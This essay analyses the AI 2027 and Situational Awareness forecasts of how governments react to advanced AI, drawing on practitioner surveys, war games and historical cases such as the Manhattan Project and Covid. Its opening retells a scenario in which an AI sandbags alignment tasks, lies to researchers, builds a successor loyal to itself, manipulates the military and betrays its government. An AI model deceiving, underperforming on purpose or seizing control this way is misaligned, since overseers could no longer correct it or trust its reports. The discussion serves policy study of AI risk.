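In September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and raises the multiplier to 50. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as though it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that examine its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. Any one of these signs could be innocent, but the researchers find the pattern worrying and circulate a memo. The safety team asks the company to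 stop using Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. The executives hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The Times article also describes Agent-4's abilities with bioweapons and persuasion, and its capacity to automate most office work. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments realize that Washington has been showing them obsolete models. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

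The White House is already nervous before the leak, because AI progress has repeatedly surprised it over the past year. By October it has placed its own people inside OpenBrain, wiretapped the company's staff and asked for plans to attack Chinese data centers. The leak brings in Congress, the public and foreign governments, and speeds up an awakening that began in February.

The newspaper report may also give the President new information. His earlier fears were mostly about speed and China. In August, OpenBrain told him its models were obedient, and AI 2027 never mentions anyone taking the researchers' memo to the White House. If nobody did, he learned from a newspaper that the safety team at his country's most important AI project thought the AI was working against them.

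The wider awakening therefore depends on more luck than the one in the White House. OpenBrain has to catch Agent-4, and AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" the company would not. Someone then has to leak the evidence, after the new clearances have removed some of the people most likely to do so. If either step failed, the pace of research would probably still alarm the White House, but Congress and most allies could stay uninformed for much longer.

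The government responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, in which several government employees manage the company jointly with its leaders. The administration worries that the AI may be misaligned, that it may cause more ordinary problems such as job losses, and that a private company with so much power might not share the country's aims. It considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest. It then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that the government has fixed this. No legislators appear to sit on the committee. Congress can now investigate OpenBrain, but it still has no vote on what the company does with Agent-4.

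### A 6–4 vote and two endings

The committee first has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say slowing down would lose America its lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

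The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, where public pressure and its members' own fears lead it to that decision. Two members changing their votes would reverse either result. The leak happens in both endings, so in the story public anger makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee it. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then worked out what would most likely have to happen, from the same starting point, for people to stay in control.

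**In the race ending**, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. In November, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most Americans favor talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress are using Agent-5 as an adviser, most of them for hours a day. According to the story, December is probably the last month in which people have any realistic chance of keeping control. It comes about two months after the committee first meets. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and generals reluctantly take people out of the loop.

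**In the slowdown ending**, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying and shuts it down. It then builds a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, so in November the President uses the Defense Production Act, as officials had planned in August. He effectively closes the AGI projects of the five largest American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The competitors' leaders agree not to fight this in court in exchange for places in the merged project.

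The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. All members must approve any change to the goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its models to follow. They can also read the logs of one another's conversations with the most advanced models, so nobody can secretly use superintelligent help against the others.

Even this government doesn't stay cautious for long. In December, it takes no action on a deal with China and tightens export controls instead. In February 2028, its AI describes three strategies, including a compromise with Beijing, and the President chooses to race for outright victory. The two countries agree on a treaty only in July, after their AIs have negotiated it, and begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AIs. China's AI secretly betrays its own government, which falls around 2030. Most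 people become much better off, but a tiny group controls the AIs. During the 2028 election campaign, the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control them. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American government takes most of its drastic steps over AI after the vote, when it has already woken up to AI. The administrations in the two endings have the same information until the vote, and for the first few months afterward they differ mainly in whether they believe a group of worried researchers.

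### How the forecast has held up

AI 2027's technical predictions have held up better than its political ones. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the best score on a standard programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. At 65% of the scenario's speed, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slowed as the team expected.

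The same review found that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, rather than the three to nine months that the scenario gives OpenBrain. A company with such a short lead would find it harder to keep a model like Agent-2 secret for long, because a competitor might soon release something similar. It would also have less time to spend on safety before others overtook it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the overall pace was 70% to 90% of the scenario's. As far as the team could tell, China's awakening, which the scenario set in mid-2026, "has not yet happened", because the Communist Party had not merged the country's AI projects or given computing power top priority. The team's biggest error was in predicting how much AI would be on people's minds. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no change, but the team thought AI had become much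 more prominent in the past year and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey.

Some newspapers reported that the team had postponed its predictions. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described substantial errors in the coverage. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was already 2030 when the scenario came out. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, the medians for the slightly easier milestone of automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for their colleague Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

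Three months later, the team's timelines became much shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) responded to an estimate by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November 2026.

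If METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of AI 2027. November 2026 would then correspond to about April 2027 in the story, after the briefing and the theft. Everyone on the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the story, this arrives in August 2027, when the intelligence explosion alarms the White House. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that METR's estimate was leading many other people to reconsider their forecasts, though he also found many skeptics (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*).

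These newer dates don't predict when a government will act. Since August, the team's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government trying to slow it down. The November update calls for slowing it down through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Kokotajlo has also taken his case to Congress. According to the AI Futures Project, he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, a year before Congress hears about Agent-4 from the leak in AI 2027.

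## What does each scenario assume about how officials see AI, and do real officials see it that way?

How quickly a government reacts to AI depends partly on what its officials already think of it. Situational Awareness and AI 2027 describe those officials rather differently.

| Assumption | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| How belief spreads | Scientists, executives and officials come to agree, mostly from public evidence | A company tells a small circle, and most of Washington lags behind |
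| What officials see in AI | A decisive military technology, in the same class as nuclear weapons | A hacking tool first, and a threat to the military balance months later |
| Whom they trust | Not the companies, because no chief executive should command such a weapon | The company's assurances, and advisers from the tech industry |
| What they discount | AGI itself, until it is close | Superintelligence, because it sounds like science fiction, and misalignment |
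| How competent they are | Late and clumsy, then capable of a sudden, enormous effort | Cautious, fairly well organized, and repeatedly surprised |

Aschenbrenner models his officials on the spring of 2020. As Covid spread, he recalls, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, and within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Such officials ignore a trend for as long as they can, then act drastically. The President in *AI 2027* instead moves step by step, each time in response to the latest surprise.

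The AI 2027 team had something more systematic to go on than an analogy, because it had watched people play the officials.

### The games behind AI 2027

In the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, people played governments, companies and AI systems and decided what to do as events unfolded. Each exercise has 8 to 14 players and lasts four hours, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The list may be incomplete, but it includes nobody from the White House, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, where almost all the informed officials in the story work.

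Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes one session in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The dozen people at the table included a President, a chief of staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace set out in AI 2027 whatever the players did or believed. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values, and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests.

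The game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. OpenBrain has briefed the government by then, so the players skip the part in which officials first learn about the technology and decide whether to believe it. The AI Futures Project chose the starting date partly because it thinks major government intervention is unlikely before a company has automated research engineering. That may be right, but the games can't provide evidence for it because they are built on that assumption.

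The person playing the President also has an easier job than a real President. The players all know that the AI will keep improving on schedule, so nobody has to wonder whether the company is exaggerating, and no war or budget fight competes for the President's attention during the four hours. These conditions should make the players more alert than real officials, yet the AI Futures Project reports that governments in the game are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. This is modest evidence for the passive side of how AI 2027 portrays officials, since a busy cabinet can neglect AI more easily than people playing a game about it.

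The feedback from more than 100 people has a similar limitation. Those who agreed to be named include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic about current AI methods, so the team did consult people who disagreed with it. But most of the named reviewers research AI or write about AI policy for a living. They can say whether a President's decision looks foolish to them, but that doesn't establish whether a President would make it.

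Other organizers have run into the same difficulty. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 sessions, held over four years, of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about possible AI futures. They concluded that AI races are destabilizing, that international cooperation is crucial and that company and national interests are hard to reconcile. They also count exposing players to the complexities of governing AI as one of the game's successes. But a game that teaches players about AI risk is a slightly awkward way to find out how people who haven't been taught about it would behave.

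### Games that start before anyone believes

The research institute RAND has run exercises that come closer to testing an awakening. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players in a simulated National Security Council meeting had to recommend a course of action to the President. First they received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they heard that a leading American company had crossed a threshold it called AGI and wanted direct government support.

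The players had to decide whether these claims were true. They wanted the government to have its own way to track frontier AI at home and abroad, and to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Participants in another simulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, also struggled to verify intelligence, in their case about AGI in China.

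In AI 2027, by contrast, officials accept the February briefing at once. The difference probably comes from what each company asks officials to believe. OpenBrain shows them a model that can hack, which the Pentagon can check by running the model against a test network. A claim to have reached AGI is harder to check because it depends on how AGI is defined, and its importance depends on a forecast. It is therefore fairly plausible that hacking would be the first thing to impress officials, as it is in AI 2027, while Aschenbrenner's consensus that AGI is near looks harder to reach.

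RAND's players also disagreed about what to do, even though they had the same briefing. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. AI 2027 depicts a similar split in its 6–4 votes.

RAND is also better placed to recruit officials. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew 119 participants from senior government officials, analysts and subject experts for ten sessions about an AI-designed virus. Even so, Girven, who works on the exercises, describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises show which questions officials would find difficult, but not how often real officials would ask them.

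### Asking the practitioners

The best direct evidence on how officials see AI comes from a survey of 111 national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 87% had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Of those, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries.

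Each person answered more than 70 questions, many multiple-choice and others open-ended. For the timing of AGI, they gave a best guess, an early date and a late date. Only those with relevant expertise answered the detailed sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and biological and chemical weapons, so some results come from 42 people.

The sample leans heavily toward people who already cared about AI. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions. Some 93% of those who answered had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy before, and 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, supported the project. The survey also ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had alarmed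 Washington, so it doesn't show what officials thought beforehand. The results are best read as the views of the most AI-aware part of the national security establishment in mid-2026. A random sample of officials would probably be less worried and perhaps more confused.

### An informed minority without a secret

Most of these practitioners expect AGI. Their median best guess for systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that professional forecasters give similar dates. Aschenbrenner, writing two years earlier, expected AGI around 2027, so even this group expects it several years later than he did.

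The respondents disagree with both scenarios more sharply about what happens after AGI. The median respondent expected about five years between AGI and superintelligence, and twenty people said it would never happen. Aschenbrenner allows about three years, and AI 2027 only months. An official who expects five years can reasonably plan to write the rules after AGI arrives. On AI 2027's timetable, the chance to keep control would run out during that official's first consultation on those rules.

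When asked what the national security community most misunderstands about AI, respondents pointed above all to its speed. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others described colleagues who were only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago. People who work on a subject often think everyone else neglects it, so these answers warrant some skepticism. Still, the description resembles Washington in AI 2027, where a few people understand what is happening and the rest underestimate it.

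But the divide seems to have a different cause. In AI 2027, officials outside the circle are ignorant mainly because OpenBrain hasn't shown them its models. The practitioners in the survey hold views close to those of public forecasters, so they probably didn't need secret briefings to form them. They seem to differ from their colleagues more in their interest in AI than in their access to information. If so, Aschenbrenner is right that public evidence can persuade officials, but it persuades those who are paying attention and won't necessarily lead to a wider consensus.

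There is much less evidence about Congress. About 16 of the respondents with government experience, or one in six, had worked there as members, staff or in support agencies. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting between two Democratic representatives, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND and other institutions. Participants broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could seriously threaten the economy, national security and global stability, but they considered timelines uncertain and "AGI" a contested idea. Foster is a physicist and Lieu has a degree in computer science, so they are not typical legislators. Still, the meeting suggests that politicians can take the dangers seriously without agreeing that AGI is near, whereas in Aschenbrenner's account they first come to believe that it is.

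Vice President Vance's example shows that public evidence can reach the top of government. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), published on 15 May. Six days later, the newspaper published Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

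Vance had read AI 2027, a story in which racing China leads to human extinction, and his first concern about a pause was still China. Officials can evidently read the scenario without accepting its conclusions. In the story, OpenBrain's defenders make the same argument about China before the committee votes in October 2027. One answer doesn't amount to a policy, though, and Vance did treat the question as a real one. A year later he called Pope Leo XIV's warning about the risks of AI "profound", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026).

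### Hacking first, but as a tool

Officials in AI 2027 see Agent-2 as a hacker. The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also put cybersecurity near the top of almost every list. Asked which national security functions could benefit most from AI, 78% chose cybersecurity and defense capabilities, 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning, and 34% chose scientific and military innovation, which came third. Of the 42 people who answered the cyber section, 92% thought existing AI agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 57% expected AI to favor attackers in the near term.

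The practitioners' focus on hacking was weaker when they allocated funding. They divided 100 points among six technologies that could be combined with AI, such as biotechnology, robotics and quantum computing. Software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, compared with just under 17 in an even split. The other five were all within two points of an even share.

The US Army's priorities fit the same pattern. On 27 April 2026, it brought 14 security executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon, with the aim of adopting AI agents for cyber defense more quickly (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). The Pentagon in AI 2027 is more excited about attack, but the same skills serve both attack and defense, and an army has obvious reasons to publicize its defensive work.

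Aschenbrenner's officials go further and conclude that AI will decide wars. Some practitioners are moving toward that view, with 54% expecting AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China and only 7% expecting it to lower the risk. But several complained that the government still sees AI as "a tool to acquire" and overlooks how it changes deterrence and the time available for decisions. RAND's players also debated whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. An official who sees AI as an excellent hacking tool will want to buy it, protect it and deny it to China, even without a view about superintelligence. AI 2027's narrower account therefore describes these officials better than Aschenbrenner's.

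### Dependence without much trust

Real practitioners seem to be as suspicious of AI companies as Aschenbrenner expects, and as dependent on them as the President in AI 2027.

Many who answered Tkeshelashvili and colleagues in their own words were scornful. One wrote that firms keep promising that everything is possible while their models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Others worried that the companies would use their expertise to shape policy for profit. Several preferred sharing information with industry over starting a new Manhattan Project, which they feared would make the government even more reliant on a few firms.

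Yet respondents broadly agreed that the government lacks the technical staff to check what companies tell it. It has few benchmarks of its own and no reliable way to verify how a system behaves before using it. About three-quarters rated model testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, though the government can't do much of it independently.

Distrust is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a company assures the White House that a new model won't deceive its operators, a suspicious official who can't test the model can believe the company, refuse to use the model or ask for more time. Refusing or waiting risks losing the lead to China, which appears to be close behind. AI 2027's President could therefore be as cynical as the practitioners in the survey and still make the same decisions.

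A survey of career officials, officers and outside experts can't show which personal advisers a president consults. If he prefers to listen to industry leaders, as in the story, skepticism lower in the government won't change much.

### Taking loss of control seriously, up to a point

AI 2027 looks least accurate in assuming that officials dismiss misalignment, at least as a description of individuals. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

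The question covers both an AI agent that slips out of a test environment for an afternoon and one that has taken over the world, since both are operating outside human control, so the 33% is not a forecast of AI takeover. Companies and testers reported several incidents of the milder kind in the weeks after the survey closed. A more precise question asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and the answers were lower. Among respondents, 26% put it at 10% or higher, and most of the rest chose lower figures. A majority put the chance of extinction below 1%.

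Those figures are still remarkable for generals and diplomats. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate of catastrophic risk and the maximum risk society should accept, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their maximum and another 16% put it in the same range. But about half the sample gave no usable pair of answers, and a quarter of those asked for a maximum were too uncertain to name one. The people who have thought hardest about catastrophe may be the most willing to give numbers, so the combined 61% probably overstates the alarm in the whole group.

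Some respondents do fit AI 2027's description. A vocal minority said AGI and superintelligence were not useful ideas, and several suspected that companies were bending the definitions to attract investment. This objection is more respectable than saying the ideas sound like science fiction, but it has much the same effect, because an official who holds it has little reason to prepare for AGI or superintelligence.

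Officials also give misalignment lower priority when they have to choose among threats. When asked to rank their top three, 72% of respondents included deliberate misuse by adversaries, while 39% included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. Respondents thought their community underrates loss of control and has no procedure for acting on a warning sign. These priorities would produce contingency plans that focus more on China than on misalignment, much as in AI 2027.

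Official policy has been blunter. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pentagon officials had evidently heard of misalignment and decided to accept the risk. AI 2027 is wrong about what many informed officials privately believe but fairly close on what their departments do. This is more discouraging than if officials were unaware of the risk, because a briefing could fix that.

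The practitioners do want firm limits on some uses of AI. In the survey, 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command systems by itself. A smaller majority, 56%, supported a ban on lethal weapons that act without human authorization. These results suggest that generals under pressure to remove humans from military decisions, as in AI 2027's race ending, would resist longest over nuclear weapons.

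### Slow agencies and sudden decisions

Both works expect officials to be slow, and the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues agree. Asked for the biggest gaps in America's defenses against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response, the most common answer, followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and companies (38%). In written answers, respondents blamed outdated purchasing rules, data that one office can't share with another, and a culture that "confuses caution with control". The procurement delays in AI 2027 are consistent with these complaints.

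They were also divided on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system: 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical, with only 5% very confident. The government in Situational Awareness needs such signs to become frightened at all, while the one in AI 2027 gets them from inside the leading company and is still repeatedly surprised.

In the survey's foreword, Philip Reiner, who runs the institute, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, argue that practitioners have already largely reached the right verdict on AI, but that this hasn't been enough to make their institutions act. This fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which officials act once they agree. The practitioners largely agree, at least on the need for guardrails, but have little confidence that anyone will provide them.

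Aschenbrenner could reply that his consensus has to include people with the power to act, and that he expects a slow bureaucracy before the sudden turn. RAND's exercises give him some support. The players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, and Predd and colleagues note that this response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A president who came to share that belief wouldn't have to wait for procurement officials to share it too.

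## Have governments mobilized before without a disaster?

Governments have mobilized without a disaster before, but not often. The clearest case is the American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. It harmed nobody, but within a year the United States had created two new agencies and passed a law to fund science education. The two precedents that Aschenbrenner uses, the atomic bomb and Covid, support him less well, because the bomb was developed during a world war and Covid was itself a disaster.

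### Focusing events and policy windows

Officials know about far more problems than they can work on. The best-known account of how they choose comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on American health and transport policy for a 1984 book. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office, what interest groups want and how officials read the public mood. A big change becomes possible when all three meet, in what he called a policy window.

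Statistics about a problem can open a policy window, but Kingdon thought they often need help from a "focusing event". According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), he meant a crisis, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. A standard example is the 1989 wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez off Alaska. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

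A disaster doesn't guarantee such a result. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that they lead to different kinds of politics. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant changed much less than the oil spill did, because its effects were hard to see and people had already taken sides on nuclear power.

Most policy windows close without being used. They also do little for people who have no plan ready, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

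### Does a leap in AI fit the definition?

Birkland made Kingdon's idea more precise so that researchers could measure it. In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm affects a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

The definition doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so a frightening demonstration of AI could qualify. But all the events in Birkland's book were disasters or accidents, so they provide little evidence of how well a harmless event mobilizes governments.

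A leap in AI meets some parts of the definition of a focusing event better than others. The release of a new model is sudden, even if the research behind it was gradual. However, Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, is wary of counting technological changes as focusing events, since they may look abrupt but tend to build up over years. Aschenbrenner also expects a leap on the scale of 2023 every year, so these leaps would not be rare, and people could get used to them. But DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events seldom open policy windows and that experience has to accumulate, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner predicts.

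The harm from AI is harder to locate than the harm from an oil spill, which damages a particular coastline and angers the people who fish there. A model that could break into any power grid threatens everyone slightly, so no town or industry has a special reason to lobby about it.

The two scenarios differ on the requirement that everyone finds out together. A public release meets it, but OpenBrain's private briefing in *AI 2027* does not. This matters because a small group that controls an issue can usually keep it quiet. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a "policy monopoly", a stable arrangement in which a few participants control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. A focusing event can break up such a monopoly, while a private briefing adds a few members to it. OpenBrain and the White House have something like a policy monopoly until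 the leak in October 2027.

The theory therefore allows for an awakening without a disaster but can't be used to estimate how likely one is. The table summarizes some historical cases, including two in which officials heard a clear warning and did not mobilize.

| Case | Trigger | Delay | Response | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939–41 | Fear of a German bomb, then a British report that one was feasible | 26 months from Einstein's letter to approval of a serious research effort, then two more to full-scale work | About 130,000 workers at the peak | None from the bomb, but a world war was under way |
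| Covid in the US, 2020 | A spreading disease | Six weeks from the World Health Organization's alarm to a national emergency | Shutdowns, and relief worth over 10% of GDP | About 5,000 deaths worldwide |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Soviet atomic test | Four months from the announcement | A new weapons program | None |
| NSC-68, 1950 | The same test and other Cold War setbacks | Stalled for ten weeks, until the Korean War | Defense spending of $58 billion instead of $13 billion | A war |
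| Sputnik, 1957 | A Soviet satellite | Four months to a new defense agency, ten to the law creating NASA | Two agencies and education funding | None |
| Y2K, late 1990s | A predicted software failure | Several years | Roughly $100 billion of repairs in the US | None |
| New Orleans flood exercise, 2004 | A simulated hurricane | Thirteen months, until the real one | Unfinished plans | None |
| Climate change, from 1988 | Scientists' warnings | Decades | Treaties, but no emergency effort | Gradual |

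### The atomic bomb

Physicists first approached the American government in March 1939, a few months after scientists in Germany discovered that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, who was working on chain reactions at Columbia University, met representatives of the navy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* says the navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but nothing else came of the meeting. The Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium* describes the military as "somewhat less than enthusiastic" and says the military provided no money.

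The physicist Leo Szilard then went to Albert Einstein, and by August they had a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. A friend of the President's delivered it in October. *The S-1 Committee* (2017), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that Roosevelt told an aide, "This requires action!" He set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards. It first met on 21 October 1939 and asked for graphite and uranium oxide for Fermi's experiments. The government made its first outlay, $6,000, in February 1940.

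Many of the experts were unsure about an atomic bomb too. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, quotes Fermi's view in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported that a bomb was possible at some point, but certainly not before 1945. The panel was right about the date, but its report disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, because he wanted to know whether uranium could affect a war that the United States might soon join. In July a second panel endorsed the first panel's report and could promise no immediate applications.

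A committee of British scientists codenamed MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Briggs locked the British reports in his safe and did not show them to his own committee. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, discovered this when he came to Washington to ask why nobody had replied. Briggs's neglect did less damage than it might have because Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had received a draft in July through their liaison office in London, and it persuaded them.

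On 9 October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and development, but he did not approve production. Bush still had to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. In November, a third American panel confirmed the main British conclusions and estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Eleven days later, the uranium committee gave one of its physicists, Ernest Lawrence, $400,000 to continue work on a single method of separation. The project had started with too little money and no deadlines, but by spring it had plenty of money and was short of time, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. It employed 130,000 workers at its peak in mid-1944, according to Blank's *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush*.

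So Roosevelt gave his approval before the United States was at war and before anyone knew that a bomb would work. Aschenbrenner is right about that much. He is also roughly right that the government moved once the scientists took the bomb seriously, although the change in 1941 came more from a specific document, the MAUD report, than from a spreading mood. A bomb had been a vague possibility until the report estimated how much uranium it would need, described how to make it and gave a date by which it could be ready. The report also came from scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt already trusted and who were not asking them for funding.

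The war was a large part of why the US government acted, though. Roosevelt took less than ten minutes to approve Bush's first research organization in June 1940, when France was about to fall. He created its more powerful successor six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. If Europe had been at peace, Einstein's letter might well have led only to a few more small grants for graphite.

Very few people had to agree. The group responsible for policy consisted of Bush, Conant, the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, and Roosevelt said he could find a way to pay. That looks more like the fifty informed officials in *AI 2027* than the broad consensus Aschenbrenner expects.

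### Covid

Governments mobilized on a very large scale against Covid, and they began before most of the deaths. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and the United States restricted travel from China the next day. Most of American life then carried on as usual for six weeks. By 13 March, when President Trump declared a national emergency, the disease had killed about 5,000 people worldwide, more than 1,000 of them in Italy, but only a few dozen in the United States. Two weeks later Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion.

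Americans were therefore acting partly on a forecast, as Aschenbrenner would like them to do with AI. But they could also see hospitals in northern Italy running out of beds. The equivalent for AI would be a system that had already killed thousands of people in another country and was now spreading through American cities, which this report would count as a disaster.

Researchers disagree about whether Covid was a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it doesn't fit the classic definition, because experts had expected a pandemic, it arrived over weeks, and it was not confined to one place. They see it as closer to a problem officials discover through accumulating statistics. But they also say statistics can accumulate so fast that they have much the same effect as a sudden shock, as happened with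 swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014.

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on this mechanism, because he expects steady trends to become impossible to ignore. But the statistics in those outbreaks counted sick and dead people, and a rising benchmark score or a doubling of revenue has no obvious victim.

Covid also gives some reason to doubt that attention leads to lasting preparation. In the pandemic's second year, DeLeo and colleagues found that it had taken over the agendas of Congress and the press but had not yet led to much learning that would help with similar hazards.

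### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A modified American weather plane picked up radioactive traces on 3 September, on a flight from Japan to Alaska, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Burr (2009) recounts that the CIA's analysts repeated that estimate on 20 September, while other parts of the government were analyzing debris from the test.

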